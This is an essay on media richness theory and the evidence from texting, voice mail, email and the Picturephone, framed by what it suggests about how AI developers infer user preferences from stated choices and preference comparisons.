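# What the failure of media richness theory teaches about inferring user preferences for AI

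## What did media richness theory say, and what counts as a preference?

Media richness theory is an account of how people choose between ways of communicating, such as a meeting, a telephone call, a letter or a printed report. Its standard statement is *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (1986), by the American management researchers Daft and Lengel. They ranked media by how much each can change a person's understanding in a short time, put face-to-face talk first, and predicted that managers would choose the highest-ranked media for ambiguous matters. A text message ranks far below a conversation because it carries no voice or face, and the reply may come in ten seconds or the next morning. Yet people took up texting to flirt, quarrel and apologise, as well as to report that the train is late, and it became one of the main ways of staying close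 to other people.

The puzzle bears on AI because developers of AI assistants have to make the same kind of inference when they decide whether an assistant should speak or write, and whether it should ask questions or get on with the task. Much of their evidence, like that of media researchers, consists of what people say they want and what they pick. How much the texting case should worry developers depends on exactly what Daft and Lengel predicted, which was narrower than "people prefer richer media".

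### Uncertainty and equivocality

The theory grew out of the question of why companies process information. The usual answer in the 1980s was that they do it to reduce uncertainty, which the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith had defined as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. Daft and Lengel illustrate uncertainty with the game of twenty questions, in which each yes-or-no answer narrows the possibilities until the player can name the object. Their workplace example is a rise in the number of clerical staff who quit. Managers know what they want to find out and whom to ask, so they run a survey.

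Equivocality, a term they took from the organisation theorist Karl Weick, is ambiguity in which a situation has several conflicting interpretations that more data alone will not resolve. For example, managers deciding whether to buy Corporation X must judge whether the purchase would fit the firm's strategy and bring the results they hope for. A survey can't settle those questions, so the managers have to talk until they agree on what problem they are trying to solve and whether the purchase would solve it.

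Daft and Lengel also explained the distinction by describing a situation as a list of variables. Uncertainty is not knowing the value of a variable on the list, and equivocality is not knowing whether a variable belongs on the list. They treated the two as independent for analysis but granted that they occur together in practice. A new product launch, for instance, may involve a lot of both.

### What makes a medium rich

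A company that lacks facts can resolve its uncertainty with more data, but equivocality calls for richer information. Daft and Lengel defined richness as "the ability of information to change understanding within a time interval". A medium is rich if it lets people with different outlooks reach a shared understanding quickly.

They traced richness to four sources:

- how fast the other party can respond, so that a speaker can check whether the point got across;
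- how many cues the medium carries, such as tone of voice, facial expression and gesture;
- how far the sender can tailor the message to one person;
- how varied a language it allows, with ordinary speech and writing above bare numbers.

The resulting order, from richest to leanest, is face-to-face talk, the telephone, personal documents such as letters and memos, impersonal written documents, and numeric documents such as a computer printout of sales figures.

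In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Relationship Between Media Richness and Managerial Information*, Lengel and Daft (1984) asked 22 academics and managers to score the richness of media from 0 to 100. All 22 gave face-to-face talk 100. The telephone averaged 86, a letter 67, a formal memo 54, a standard report 32 and a flier 17. The judges were working from a written description of richness, so their agreement shows little more than that the ranking follows from the definition.

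Text messages did not exist when the two researchers drew up the list. Nardi (2005), in *Beyond bandwidth*, counts text among the lean media, but it only partly fits that description when judged by the four sources of richness. A text matches a phone call on two of them, because it goes to one named person and uses ordinary language. Feedback can be quick, though nobody can rely on it. Text is weakest in the cues it carries. It could fairly be placed below the telephone and near the personal letter, perhaps somewhat above it.

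### The prediction

Daft and Lengel proposed that managers choose richer media the more equivocal a matter is, and lean media for routine, well-understood matters. They call it an important point that lean media work well for standard data and for messages everyone already understands. Too much richness can even interfere with communication, because a face-to-face meeting about a simple matter sends a variety of signals that may conflict. A colleague's odd expression, for example, can distract from the message.

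Daft and Lengel were more concerned about the harm from too little richness. In *Information Richness* (1983), they describe a new business-school dean who wanted to give ten outstanding professors an extra raise. Department heads nominated seventeen, each with a one-page summary. The dean could not choose from the summaries, so the department heads scored every candidate on a ten-point scale, and the ten with the highest averages got the raise. Some of the faculty complained that the best work had gone unrewarded. The next year the dean and the department heads argued over the records for a whole day, and the faculty accepted the outcome. What counts as a good professor is an equivocal question, and the first procedure had reduced it to a number. The story illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, since a second attempt might have gone better anyway.

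The 1984 study tested the theory. Lengel and Daft drew up sixty workplace messages from interviews with managers, and thirty judges rated how hard it would be for sender and receiver to reach a common understanding of each. Telling twenty subordinates the time and place of the Christmas party scored 1.3 out of 5, while working out a personality problem with one's boss scored 4.4. Then 95 managers at a petrochemical company in Houston said which medium they would prefer for each message, about half of them as senders and half as receivers. The figures are percentages of the choices made at each level of difficulty.

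| Medium chosen | Easiest messages | Fairly easy | Fairly hard | Hardest messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | 13.5 | 40.5 | 60.6 | 84.1 |
| Telephone | 18.6 | 18.3 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Letters, notes and memos | 62.4 | 40.5 | 28.4 | 10.8 |
| Reports and fliers | 5.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The pattern fits the rule but not a general taste for richness, since most choices for the easiest messages went to paper. The rule does not easily explain why the telephone, the second-richest medium, loses share as messages get harder. Perhaps hard messages call for the richest medium, or perhaps colleagues in the same company could easily talk in person.

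Lengel and Daft had not expected the managers to agree so much more about hard messages than about easy ones. Their explanation was that a rich medium can carry an easy message, though wastefully, but a lean medium cannot adequately carry a hard one. The theory is therefore strictest about hard messages. Lengel and Daft were cautious about the result because the personnel department had picked the sample and other things might affect the choice of medium, including time pressure, workload, physical access and what a medium symbolises.

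*Message Equivocality, Media Selection, and Manager Performance* (Daft, Lengel and Trevino, 1987), a later field study, found the same matching of media to messages among middle and senior managers, with high performers more sensitive to it than low performers. This hints that the rule is good advice as well as a description of habit, but it cannot show that following the rule made those managers perform better.

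All of this concerns offices, but it extends easily to private life because Daft and Lengel counted emotion among the things that make a message hard. Lengel and Daft observed that emotional messages are easy to misread because they are personal and subjective. Daft and Lengel had written a year earlier that memos, reports and other written media give people no means of conveying personal feelings. Later readers applied the theory beyond offices. A university teaching page, AURA Lab's *media richness theory*, presents it as predicting that voice and video should outperform text for ambiguous, relational or high-stakes exchanges.

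So a parent who texts all day about pick-up times is doing what the theory predicts, however many messages they send. Evidence against the theory would be people choosing text for an equivocal or emotional matter when they could have called or met.

### Two theories closer to "richer is better"

Before media richness theory, John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie set out social presence theory in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976). Social presence is the degree to which a medium lets people experience the other party as a real person who is there with them. Short and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate media on scales such as cold to warm and impersonal to personal. In their theory, too, the right medium depends on the task, since bargaining or settling a quarrel needs a good deal of presence and passing on routine information needs little. But unlike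 a scale of information capacity, a scale from cold to warm has a good end and a bad end, so it is easy to slide from "a call is warmer than a letter" to "people who care about each other will call".

Ned Kock, an information-systems researcher, argued in *Behavior Toward E-Communication Tools* (2001) that natural selection fitted human beings for talking face to face. Our ancestors communicated through faces and sounds for millions of years, whereas the earliest cave paintings, a first step towards writing, are about 30,000 years old. Kock concluded that inherited traits bias people towards preferring face-to-face interaction "for most tasks, particularly those requiring intense communication". He also proposed that people will find an electronic medium more adequate, and less tiring to use, the more it preserves features of face-to-face talk, such as seeing and hearing the other person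 and getting an answer at once. Kock developed the point about effort in a 2004 paper, *The Psychobiological Model*, and the approach became known as media naturalness theory, where naturalness means a medium's similarity to face-to-face talk.

Kock's theory differs from the matching rule in routine cases. Daft and Lengel treat an easy message as a reason to choose a lean medium, while Kock thinks it only weakens the pull towards a natural one. Widespread texting is therefore more of a problem for Kock, although Kock allowed that social influences can curb a biological instinct. Kock also pointed out that most studies support one part of media richness theory, that people perceive face-to-face talk as the richest medium. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a person can agree that a visit is richer than a text and still send the text.

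Media richness and social presence theories are both open to Nardi's criticism that they focus on how much information flows through a channel and give too little weight to whether people feel connected, committed to a joint undertaking and able to get each other's attention. If Nardi is right, a medium's capacity is at best one of the things a person might want from it.

### Stated and revealed preference

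There are two standard ways to define what a person wants. A stated preference is what they say they want, in a survey, an interview or a written instruction. A revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from their choices. The 95 managers in Houston gave stated preferences, since they ticked boxes for messages they did not have to send. The two researchers often cited a study by Henry Mintzberg, who had instead watched executives at work and saw that they mostly talked.

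Suppose a man tells a researcher that he always prefers to settle disagreements with his sister by phone, but his message history shows that they had their last six disagreements by text. His stated preference is for calls, but his revealed preference is for texts.

The brother's survey answer may miss a good deal. He is calm when he gives it, the quarrel is imagined, and he may never have noticed his own habit. He may also give the answer a good brother would give. Some of what influences him when his sister is angry may be hard to put into words, or may not occur to him until they are quarrelling.

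The message history has a different gap, because it records what he did but not why. His sister may work nights and never pick up, in which case he had no real choice and his texts don't reveal a preference. He may want time to word a reply, or not want people in the next room to hear. He may text out of habit and regret it every time. A text differs from a call in many attributes, meaning properties of an option that may affect how much a person values it, and an observer can't tell from the choice alone which of them mattered. The same problem arises with Mintzberg's managers. Lengel and Daft suggested that those managers talked so much because they "probably were dealing with high translation communications", meaning messages that are hard to get across, but they could say only "probably" because watching people talk does not show why they do it.

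Preference learning uses evidence like this to train an AI system, with human comparisons, ratings or choices in place of a hand-written objective. Developers use it because nobody can write a rule that scores every possible answer for helpfulness or tact, while most people can tell which of two answers they like better. In a common version, an assistant produces two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. The developer collects many of these marks and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. The person's mark is partly a choice and partly an opinion that the developer asked for. In its simplest form it comes without a reason, so a click for the longer answer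 looks the same whether the person valued the detail, the courtesy or the confident tone.

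## Did texting prove the theory wrong?

Mobile operators built text messaging to send notices to their customers. In *Texters not Talkers* (2007), Ruth Rettie, a British researcher on mobile phone use, recounts a 1999 industry forecast that the service would disappear within three years. In 2006, people in the UK sent 42 billion messages.

The forecast that texting would fail was more reasonable than it now looks. Anyone who could send a text in 1999 could also call, and a text is less rich than a call on Daft and Lengel's scale. Texts were also tedious to write, because most handsets had only number keys and the letter S took four presses. A forecaster who thought people wanted the richest contact the technology allowed would have expected texting to fail. It is harder to say whether media richness theory made the same mistake, since according to the theory people will use lean media for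 much of what they tell each other.

### How much people text

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, publishes the fullest figures. Its *Personal online communication services* (2023) covers the decade to 2022, and its *Telecommunications Market Data Update Q1 2026* (2026) updates the counts of texts and mobile calls. The call minutes for 2012 and 2022 are Ofcom figures reported in TelecomLead's *Messaging Apps Trump Phone Calls for UK Adults*. SMS is the original text service, and MMS is the version that carries pictures.

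| UK, billions per year | SMS and MMS texts | Messages on apps | Minutes of mobile calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 42 | – | – |
| 2012 | 151 | about 100 | 132 |
| 2022 | 36 | over 1,300 | 170 |
| 2024 | 28 | – | 158 |
| 2025 | 21.5 | – | 149 |

People in Britain have moved from SMS to apps such as WhatsApp, which 74% of British adults who use the internet opened on an average day in May 2025, according to Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026). The number of SMS texts sent in 2025 was about half that of 2006, and in the first three months of 2026 it was down another 21% on a year earlier. Counting only those texts would make texting look like a fad. In the United States, SMS and MMS traffic is still growing, and reached nearly 2.2 trillion messages in 2024, some 42 billion more than the year before, according to the wireless industry's *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025).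 The move to apps makes little difference to media richness theory, because a typed message has no more tone of voice on WhatsApp than by SMS.

Totals like these can't refute the theory, because nobody knows how many of the messages were about anything equivocal. Texting also didn't simply replace talking. Between 2012 and 2022, while messages on apps multiplied thirteenfold, mobile call time in the UK rose by more than a quarter, though some of those calls probably moved over from landlines. Mobile call time has fallen since, and total call time, including landlines, dropped 7% in 2025.

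Counting messages also overstates text's share of communication. Suppose the average message is ten words long and a phone conversation runs to 150 words a minute. On those rough guesses, the British still exchanged about 25 trillion words in mobile calls in 2022, nearly twice the 13 trillion or so in their messages.

Opinion surveys don't settle the question either. In Ofcom's 2026 report, 92% of people called phone calls essential or fairly important for keeping up with friends and family, and 90% said the same of text messages. In 2023, around two thirds of people aged 16 to 44 told Ofcom they would rather go a day without mobile calls than without their favourite messaging apps. But those apps also carry voice calls, so this doesn't show that they prefer texting to talking.

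### Testing the theory on newer media

A better test is to ask people which of two media, one richer than the other, they would use for an equivocal matter. El-Shinnawy and Markus (1992) did this with voice mail and email in *Media Richness Theory and New Electronic Communication Media*, years before most people had a mobile phone. The other person replies later in both media, so neither has an advantage in feedback, but voice mail is richer by the theory's standards because it carries tone of voice. If the theory is right, people should prefer voice mail for equivocal matters.

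The study took place at the headquarters of an aerospace and defence company, where 31 people, from clerks to vice presidents, regularly used both voice mail and email. They marked their preference on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer voice mail) to 5 (strongly prefer email), with 3 meaning no difference. El-Shinnawy and Markus took seven of the situations from Daft and Lengel's own work, in which thirty judges had rated them highly equivocal.

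| Situation | Average score | Statistically clear preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a sensitive new employee that she mishandled a personnel conflict | 4.35 | Yes, for email |
| Presenting confusing changes in benefits to twenty subordinates | 3.71 | Yes, for email |
| Getting a colleague to explain an unfamiliar technical matter | 3.65 | Yes, for email |
| Working out a personality problem with one's boss | 3.35 | No |
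| Asking a subordinate who is a friend about a padded expense report | 3.26 | No |
| Working out a new subordinate's confusing terminology | 3.16 | No |
| Getting the boss to clarify an ambiguous directive | 2.90 | No |
| All seven together | 3.48 | Yes, for email |

On average, the staff preferred email, contrary to the theory, and chance alone would produce a gap that size less than one time in a hundred. But they had no clear preference in four of the seven cases, so "people preferred email for difficult matters" is a little strong. It is safer to say that they did not clearly prefer voice mail in any of the seven, even though it carries the sound of a voice. Email scored highest for the awkward conversation with the new employee, where a reader of Daft and Lengel would most expect tone of voice to matter.

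For reducing uncertainty, in tasks such as exchanging files, figures and long messages, the average was 4.05, which is what the theory predicts.

El-Shinnawy and Markus also interviewed the staff about their reasons. One said, "If it's sticky and requires negotiation, I definitely go for email", explaining that email left a record that was easy to file and print. Others felt that people thought typed messages through but rambled in spoken ones. Some saw no value in hearing a voice, and one complained that spoken messages were harder to interpret. The staff reserved voice mail for brief notices and requests to call back.

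A defender of the theory has two replies. The first is that email may have won because it was the better-made tool. The company's voice mail was clumsy: a mailbox held about ten messages, listeners had to go through them in order, and a sender who misspoke had to start again. This explanation is probably true, but it doesn't help the theory much, since ease of editing and filing was not among the four sources of richness. The second reply, which El-Shinnawy and Markus raised themselves, is more serious. Quick feedback may matter more than the other sources of richness. If so, comparing email with voice mail will miss what makes rich media useful, because both lack quick feedback. The questionnaire also didn't let people say that they would rather talk in person.

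Dennis and Kinney (1998), in *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media*, studied how well people perform with different media rather than which media they choose. The theory holds that people perform better when they match the medium to the task. Dennis and Kinney had two-person teams make decisions over computer-mediated or video links, and varied both the number of cues and the speed of feedback. The participants noticed the differences in richness, but matching the medium to the task did not lead to better or faster decisions. It also made no difference to how far the partners moved towards agreement or how satisfied they were with the communication.

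Having fewer cues did slow the teams down, but it slowed them more on the less equivocal task, which is roughly the reverse of what the theory predicts. Dennis and Kinney's experiment gave pairs of people a set problem, so the result may not carry over to emotional matters, such as a couple deciding whether to separate. The result does count against the claim in the setting Daft and Lengel cared about, which was people at work trying to reach a decision.

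Results from actual workplaces are more favourable to the theory. In *Task Analyzability, Use of New Media, and Effectiveness*, Rice (1992) studied online databases, email, voice mail and videoconferencing in several organisations, and asked people how well their work was going. Their tasks varied in analysability, the extent to which a person could do them by following known steps. Rice found modest support for the idea that a medium helps more when it suits the task, with stronger support for lean media than for rich ones. A poor match generally reduced the benefit rather than causing the harm that the theory had assumed.

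### The case for the defence

One study that tested the theory on texting supported it. Guo and Turner (2005), in *Messaging Media Perceptions and Preferences*, asked 50 undergraduates at an Australian university to rank five media for six activities in their group coursework. The students also rated how rich each medium was and how equivocal each activity was, measured by how unfamiliar or ill-defined they found it.

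They rated face-to-face talk as the richest medium, followed by the telephone, instant messaging, email and SMS. Their preferences mostly followed the matching rule. They ranked face-to-face talk first for the three most equivocal activities: taking a group problem to the lecturer, getting the lecturer to clarify a critical issue, and winning the group over to an idea. They ranked email first for the two least equivocal, which were telling the group about their part of the project and arranging a meeting. They ranked SMS last for every activity.

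Two results fit the theory less well. The students rated instant messaging richer than email but ranked it below email for every activity. They also put SMS last for arranging a meeting, a simple task that should suit a lean medium. Guo and Turner warned that the sample was small and suspected that students were not yet used to using these media outside private life. That suspicion is plausible, and they also cite research in which mobile users under 25 texted more often than they phoned, so young people were not avoiding texts in general. None of the six activities involved a friend, a partner or anyone's feelings. The study is therefore decent evidence that students wanted to see their lecturer about a hard problem, but it provides very little evidence about how they made up after a quarrel.

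Everyday experience also supports the theory. Many people who text all day about times, places and shopping will ring or visit when a dispute becomes serious. The spread of messaging apps offers some further support, because the apps are a little richer than SMS. Ofcom lists typing indicators and the easy sharing of photos and video among their attractions. A typing indicator provides a limited form of feedback by showing the sender that the other person is about to answer.

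Some workplace researchers still use the theory. *Channel Preference and Communication Effectiveness in Post-Pandemic Workspaces* (2025) revisited which channels employees preferred after the pandemic had pushed many offices on to digital ones. Such offices are a fairer test than the Australian students were, because by then most employees had plenty of practice with both video and chat.

The defence can't easily explain why someone who could call would text about something delicate instead. People do this, and Rettie interviewed some who preferred texting to calling. But their choice counts against the theory only if they chose texting for its own sake, and there are more mundane explanations.

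### Price, networks and handsets

Price is an obvious reason to text instead of calling. On a prepaid phone in the early 2000s, a text cost a few pence, known in advance, whereas a call cost more the longer it lasted. A teenager with two pounds of credit might text a girlfriend for that reason alone. Daft and Lengel's theory does not cover a person who would have called but could not afford to.

That explanation is weaker now, at least in Britain. In 2025 mobile operators there took about £12.4 billion from access charges and bundles, and only about £120 million from separately charged calls to British landlines and mobiles. For most customers another call costs nothing. Yet call time is falling, and people still type. Some of this may be a habit that people formed when texts were cheap and kept after that reason was gone.

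How many other people use a service also matters. El-Shinnawy and Markus pointed out that people may avoid a medium because too few others use it, or take one up because their bosses and colleagues expect it. Most messaging apps only connect people who use the same app, so each new user makes the app more useful to everyone else, which economists call a network effect. This largely explains why so many British people use WhatsApp, but it doesn't explain why they type instead of calling. WhatsApp offers text and voice at the same price, on the same phone and to the same contacts, so neither price nor equipment explains why someone texts a sister instead of ringing her. Custom still could. In a family where everybody texts, a phone call may come to seem like an emergency, and then people will text whether or not they prefer it.

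Handsets help explain the speed of the change. Ordinary mobiles could already receive texts, so nobody had to buy anything to receive one, and smartphones later made typing much less tedious. Neither advantage has anything to do with how many cues a message carries.

These explanations account for a good share of texting's growth, particularly in the early years. They don't explain why people texted even when a call was free, easy and available, and the traffic figures don't show how often that happened.

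### The Picturephone

If a lean medium succeeded partly because it was cheap and convenient, the lack of those advantages may explain why a rich one failed. In 1964 the American telephone company AT&T launched the Picturephone, which let callers see each other. It opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost between $16 and $27. According to Flashbak, customers made 71 calls in the first six months and none in the last year the booths were open.

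AT&T tried again in 1970 with a set for offices and homes, starting in Pittsburgh. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, in Invention & Technology, reports that each set needed three pairs of wires where a telephone needed one, plus an amplifier every mile, and that there was no long-distance service. The company predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, and by July 1974, according to BizTech Magazine (2017), it had five. AT&T had spent half a billion dollars on research and development.

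A. Michael Noll, who had worked at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, wrote in 1992 that the product failed because people "simply didn't want it in their businesses or homes". NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his article. He thought callers valued their privacy, and some journalists had expected this. According to Big Think, an *Atlanta Journal* writer worried about having to be "dressed and shaved at any hour from 6 a.m. to midnight" in case somebody rang.

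If Noll was right, the Picturephone is the counterpart of texting, a case of people turning down extra cues. But the sales figures can't establish that, because the Picturephone was richer than the telephone but also very expensive, and useless unless the other person had one. Researchers call such attributes bundled, meaning that they rise and fall together in every option on offer, so people's choices can't show which one matters. Someone who declined a Picturephone in 1971 might not have wanted to be seen, or might have known nobody else who had one.

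Early video calls were for the elite and for major public events, but "FaceTime, Skype and Zoom are easily accessible these days", as the historian Andrew Meade McGee told Alvino Young (2020) in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*. Video calls became ordinary once seeing the other person cost nothing extra and people carried cameras in their pockets, and Ofcom found that calls over apps increased steadily in the years to 2022. Noll's explanation was therefore too sweeping, since many people do want to see each other, at least some of the time and at the right price.

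People don't want video calls all the time, however. A family might video call a grandparent abroad on Sunday and send typed messages for the rest of the week. If people always chose the richest medium they could get for free, video would have replaced voice calls and texts, but it has replaced neither. The success of cheap video shows that the Picturephone was a better idea than its failure suggested, but it doesn't support the theory that richer is better.

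### Which claims failed

Nearly all the evidence about which medium people prefer, on both sides, came from asking them about situations they were not in. Lengel and Daft's managers and the aerospace staff filled in questionnaires, and the Australian students ranked media for imagined tasks. Dennis and Kinney did watch people communicate, but they set the conditions, so their results measure performance, not choice. Traffic figures show which media people used, but not what they said or what alternatives they had. Any verdict has to be provisional without a test that follows people through real quarrels and apologies, when they have both a phone and time to meet in person, and records which they use.

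The evidence counts most against the claim Lengel and Daft held most firmly, that a lean medium cannot adequately carry a hard message. The aerospace staff were willing to handle delicate matters by email, and people who dislike calls conduct much of their private lives by text. The claim could still be defended in part, because a person can send a difficult message by text and handle it badly. But the theory was also meant to describe which media people choose, and in private life it is wrong too often.

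The claim about performance got little support from Dennis and Kinney's experiment and only modest support from Rice's workplace data. It may hold for some tasks, but it isn't reliable as a general rule.

The theory's modest claims have held up. People see face-to-face talk as the richest medium and text as a lean one, and they use lean media for routine business.

The matching rule survives in part. It works well when one of the options is to meet in person, which the managers in Houston and the students in Australia both preferred for the hardest matters. It is less reliable when every option is remote. The Houston managers chose the telephone less often as messages got harder, the Australian students ranked instant messaging below email, which is leaner, and the aerospace staff tended to prefer a typed page to a recorded voice. Most choices on a phone are between remote options, so a medium's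 richness is a poor guide to what people will pick there.

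## What did texting offer that the theory left out?

A text carries fewer cues than a call, but it also lets the sender choose when to write, revise the message before sending it, put off reading the answer and avoid having their voice heard. Daft and Lengel either left these features out of their four sources of richness or counted them as defects.

Later explanations of why people text rely mostly on three attributes. Control is a person's ability to choose when to take part in an exchange, how to word a message and when to stop. Asynchrony means the parties need not attend or reply at the same time. Social exposure means the other party or a bystander can see, hear or judge a person while they communicate. The three are often linked, since it is hard to redraft a sentence while somebody is waiting for it. But a live chat gives people some control over their wording even when replies come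 fast, and a recorded voice message is asynchronous although it exposes the speaker's voice.

### Control

Suppose a woman has to tell her flatmate that she is moving out. If she texts, she can try several openings and put her phone away after pressing send. If she calls, she has to find the words as she goes, and he can interrupt after the first sentence. Daft and Lengel would count the interruption as an advantage of calling because it is quick feedback, but it may be her main reason to text.

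Madell (2006) ran two focus groups with fourteen students aged 18 to 20, one for the shyer students and one for the less shy, as part of a doctoral thesis at Durham University on social anxiety and how young people use phones and the internet. Madell asked the students how they used different media in their social lives, then sorted the transcripts by the themes that came up. The central theme was control over interactions. Madell later wrote up the focus groups as an article with Steven Muncer.

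Some of this control was over timing. A text didn't interrupt anybody, and instant messaging programs showed who was free to talk and let users block people they wanted to avoid. Students could also keep a conversation short. One texted friends she hadn't spoken to for a while because she was unsure how much they would have to say to each other. Another complained that on the phone you have to keep talking, and students found it easier to make an excuse and leave a typed conversation than a call. They also liked being able to delete a sentence before anyone saw it. Nobody said that phoning gave them more control.

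The students' remarks about quarrels are the hardest for media richness theory to explain. One student said that when she argued face to face she went over the top and said things she did not mean, but in an email she could make "a proper argument with a beginning, middle and an end". Another preferred email even to instant messaging when she was upset, because on instant messaging the other person could answer before she had finished. Both chose a lean medium for an emotional matter, partly because feedback was slow.

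One person's control over a conversation can leave the other worse off. A student who was angry with a friend raised the matter by instant message, and when he asked whether they could just talk about it, she refused. She had also ended a relationship by instant message because she didn't think she could cope with how the man would behave in person. Her choice shows what she wanted from the medium, but he might have preferred a conversation.

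The same students gave the theory some support. Several wanted to see the other person when a conversation was serious, and one pointed out that someone can text that they are fine while "sitting there in tears". Madell's evidence is also limited, since twelve of the fourteen students were women, all attended one university, and much of the discussion was about instant messaging and email. The groups show that young people readily cite control as a reason, but not how often it determines which medium they choose.

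Texting gives people some control over how much the other person learns about them. *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (O'Sullivan, 2000) tested a model in which people in personal relationships choose channels, as well as words, to manage the impression they make. The results supported the idea that people use phones, email and similar channels to manage information about themselves. For example, a student who has failed an exam might text the news to his parents so that they don't hear how upset he is. He chooses to text because it leaves out information, which Daft and Lengel would correctly identify as a loss.

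Ledbetter and Herbert (2022) used O'Sullivan's model to study how parents and their children communicate. They asked 715 people how likely they were to talk face to face, phone or text, and measured their concern for face, the standing a person wants to keep in other people's eyes. Concern for both parties' face predicted which channel people preferred especially strongly. So a daughter who texts her father to ask about his debts may be sparing them both embarrassment. But these were survey answers, and people may not know how much such concerns influence them.

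In 1996, Joseph Walther, an American communication researcher, proposed the hyperpersonal model, which holds that people who communicate by text can come across better than they would in person, and can form warmer relationships as a result. Walther and Whitty (2020), in *Language, Psychology, and New New Media*, describe how using language in place of nonverbal cues changes the way people present themselves, compose messages, read the messages they receive, and reinforce each other's behaviour.

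For example, a man and a woman might meet online. He can tell his best stories, hide his stammer, and take time to polish each message. She knows little else about him, so she fills the gaps with flattering guesses. Her warm replies encourage him to be as charming as she thinks he is, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

A review, *Does Recent Research Evidence Support the Hyperpersonal Model of Online Impression Management?* (2020), found support for the model in surveys, observation and experiments. In one study it describes, people with low self-esteem preferred email to a meeting for socially risky messages, such as asking for a pay rise. The review suggests that email hides signs of nerves and lets people edit the request until they are happy with it. The model probably explains more about new acquaintances than about old ones. For example, a carefully worded apology will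 not do much to change a woman's opinion of a brother she has known for thirty years.

### Asynchrony

A single scale of richness made sense while its components varied together. Walther (2012) explains in *Theories of Computer Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* that moving from a conversation to a memo means fewer cues, slower feedback, less natural language and less personal attention all at once. Email also carries few cues, but people can write it in ordinary language, address it to one person and, if both are online, get an answer quickly. Placing email on the scale therefore requires deciding which component matters most, and the theory gives no method for deciding.

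Dennis and Valacich, in *Rethinking Media Richness* (1999), proposed giving up the single scale. These two information-systems researchers replaced it with five separate capacities, three of which have no counterpart in Daft and Lengel's list:

- Immediacy of feedback is how quickly the other party can respond. A driver getting directions by phone can say at once that she has missed the turning.
- Symbol variety is the number of ways a medium can express something, including words, tone of voice, pictures and tables. A photograph of a broken boiler part may save a long description.
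- Parallelism is the number of conversations that can usefully go on at once. On one bus ride a man can text his mother, his boss and his football team, but he can only hold one phone call.
- Rehearsability is how far the sender can fine-tune a message before sending it. Someone writing to a bereaved friend can delete a clumsy sentence that they might have said aloud.
- Reprocessability is how far the recipient can go back over a message. A woman whose partner texts that he needs some time apart can read it again the next morning, when she is calmer, and check what he actually wrote.

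Dennis and Valacich rated nine media on these capacities. Five of the media are enough to show the pattern. A range means the rating depends on how people set up and use the medium.

| Medium | Feedback | Symbol variety | Parallelism | Rehearsing | Rereading or replaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | high | low to high | low | low | low |
| Telephone | medium | low | low | low | low |
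| Voice mail | low | low | low | low to medium | high |
| Email | low to medium | low to high | medium | high | high |
| Live chat | medium | low to medium | medium | low to medium | low to medium |

Dennis and Valacich reject the idea that face-to-face talk is the richest medium in general, because no medium scores highest on every measure they compare. Their list did not include text messages, but a text today would probably score much like an email, with quicker feedback when both people are holding their phones.

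A slow reply can only count against a medium on Daft and Lengel's scale. Dennis and Valacich argue that quick feedback has drawbacks too. Both people have to be free at the same time, which can take a lot of arranging. A medium that allows quick replies also leads people to expect them, and someone who has to answer at once may fall back on habit or act too soon.

In Dennis and Valacich's account, people settle equivocal questions through two processes, conveyance and convergence. Conveyance is passing on information and thinking it over. Convergence is reaching agreement on what the information means, and knowing that everyone agrees. Dennis and Valacich expect slower media to work better for conveyance and quicker media to work better for convergence.

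Two brothers deciding whether their father should move into a care home might spend a week texting each other the fees, the doctor's letter and their impressions of three homes, which each can read when he has time. Then they would talk to find out whether they agree. Daft and Lengel would recommend a rich medium for this decision because the question is ambiguous. Dennis and Valacich would recommend switching between media as the work changes. Some of Madell's students already did something like this when they texted friends to ask whether they were free for a call.

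Dennis and Valacich also expected groups with a shared history to need quick, focused exchanges less than new groups do, partly because a very simple message can call up an experience everyone remembers. They were writing about groups at work, but the point applies at least as well to couples and old friends. A man can text his wife "Same as last year?" and be understood, while a stranger would need more explanation. This may help explain why people text so much with those they know best, even though a theory based on warmth would predict that they would call or visit instead.

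Dennis and Valacich were predicting how well groups would perform, and they did not test those predictions in that paper. But the ratings for rehearsing fit one reason some of the aerospace staff El-Shinnawy and Markus studied gave for preferring email, which was that people think typed messages through. Email also rates higher than voice mail on feedback, symbol variety and parallelism in the table, so the staff's choice of email cannot show that rehearsing was what mattered.

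The newer theory has a weakness the older one did not. Dennis and Valacich write that the richest medium is the one that best provides what the situation needs. Because their theory lists five capacities, a researcher can explain almost any choice afterwards by naming one that the chosen medium had. The theory is informative only if someone says beforehand which capacity the situation calls for. That is fairly easy for sending a report but much harder for a quarrel, in which people are telling each other things and trying to agree at the same time.

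Asynchrony also has drawbacks. Madell's students said that sarcasm could be misread in texts and instant messages, and that a misunderstanding by text or email could turn into ill feeling because nobody cleared it up at once. Texting also involves some time pressure, because friends may expect a reply sooner than the phone requires one. One student said she became depressed when nobody texted back. The less shy group argued about whether a message that was not a question needed an answer, and most thought it did.

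Madell noticed that the students' favourite media, instant messaging and texting, allowed both quick and delayed replies. Two friends can swap ten texts in five minutes and then leave the eleventh until after dinner. The students seem to value being able to choose the pace, which a theory that gives each medium a fixed speed of feedback leaves out.

### Social exposure

Texting gives people more privacy than calling. On a call, the other person hears the pause before "I'm fine", and people nearby hear half the conversation. Someone on a crowded train can type the same words without the friend hearing them cry or the other passengers overhearing the conversation. Daft and Lengel valued cues because they help people understand each other. But a listener picks up cues whether or not the speaker wants to give them, so a medium that carries more cues also exposes people more. Bystanders can also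 overhear someone talking to an AI assistant, even though there is no human listener at the other end.

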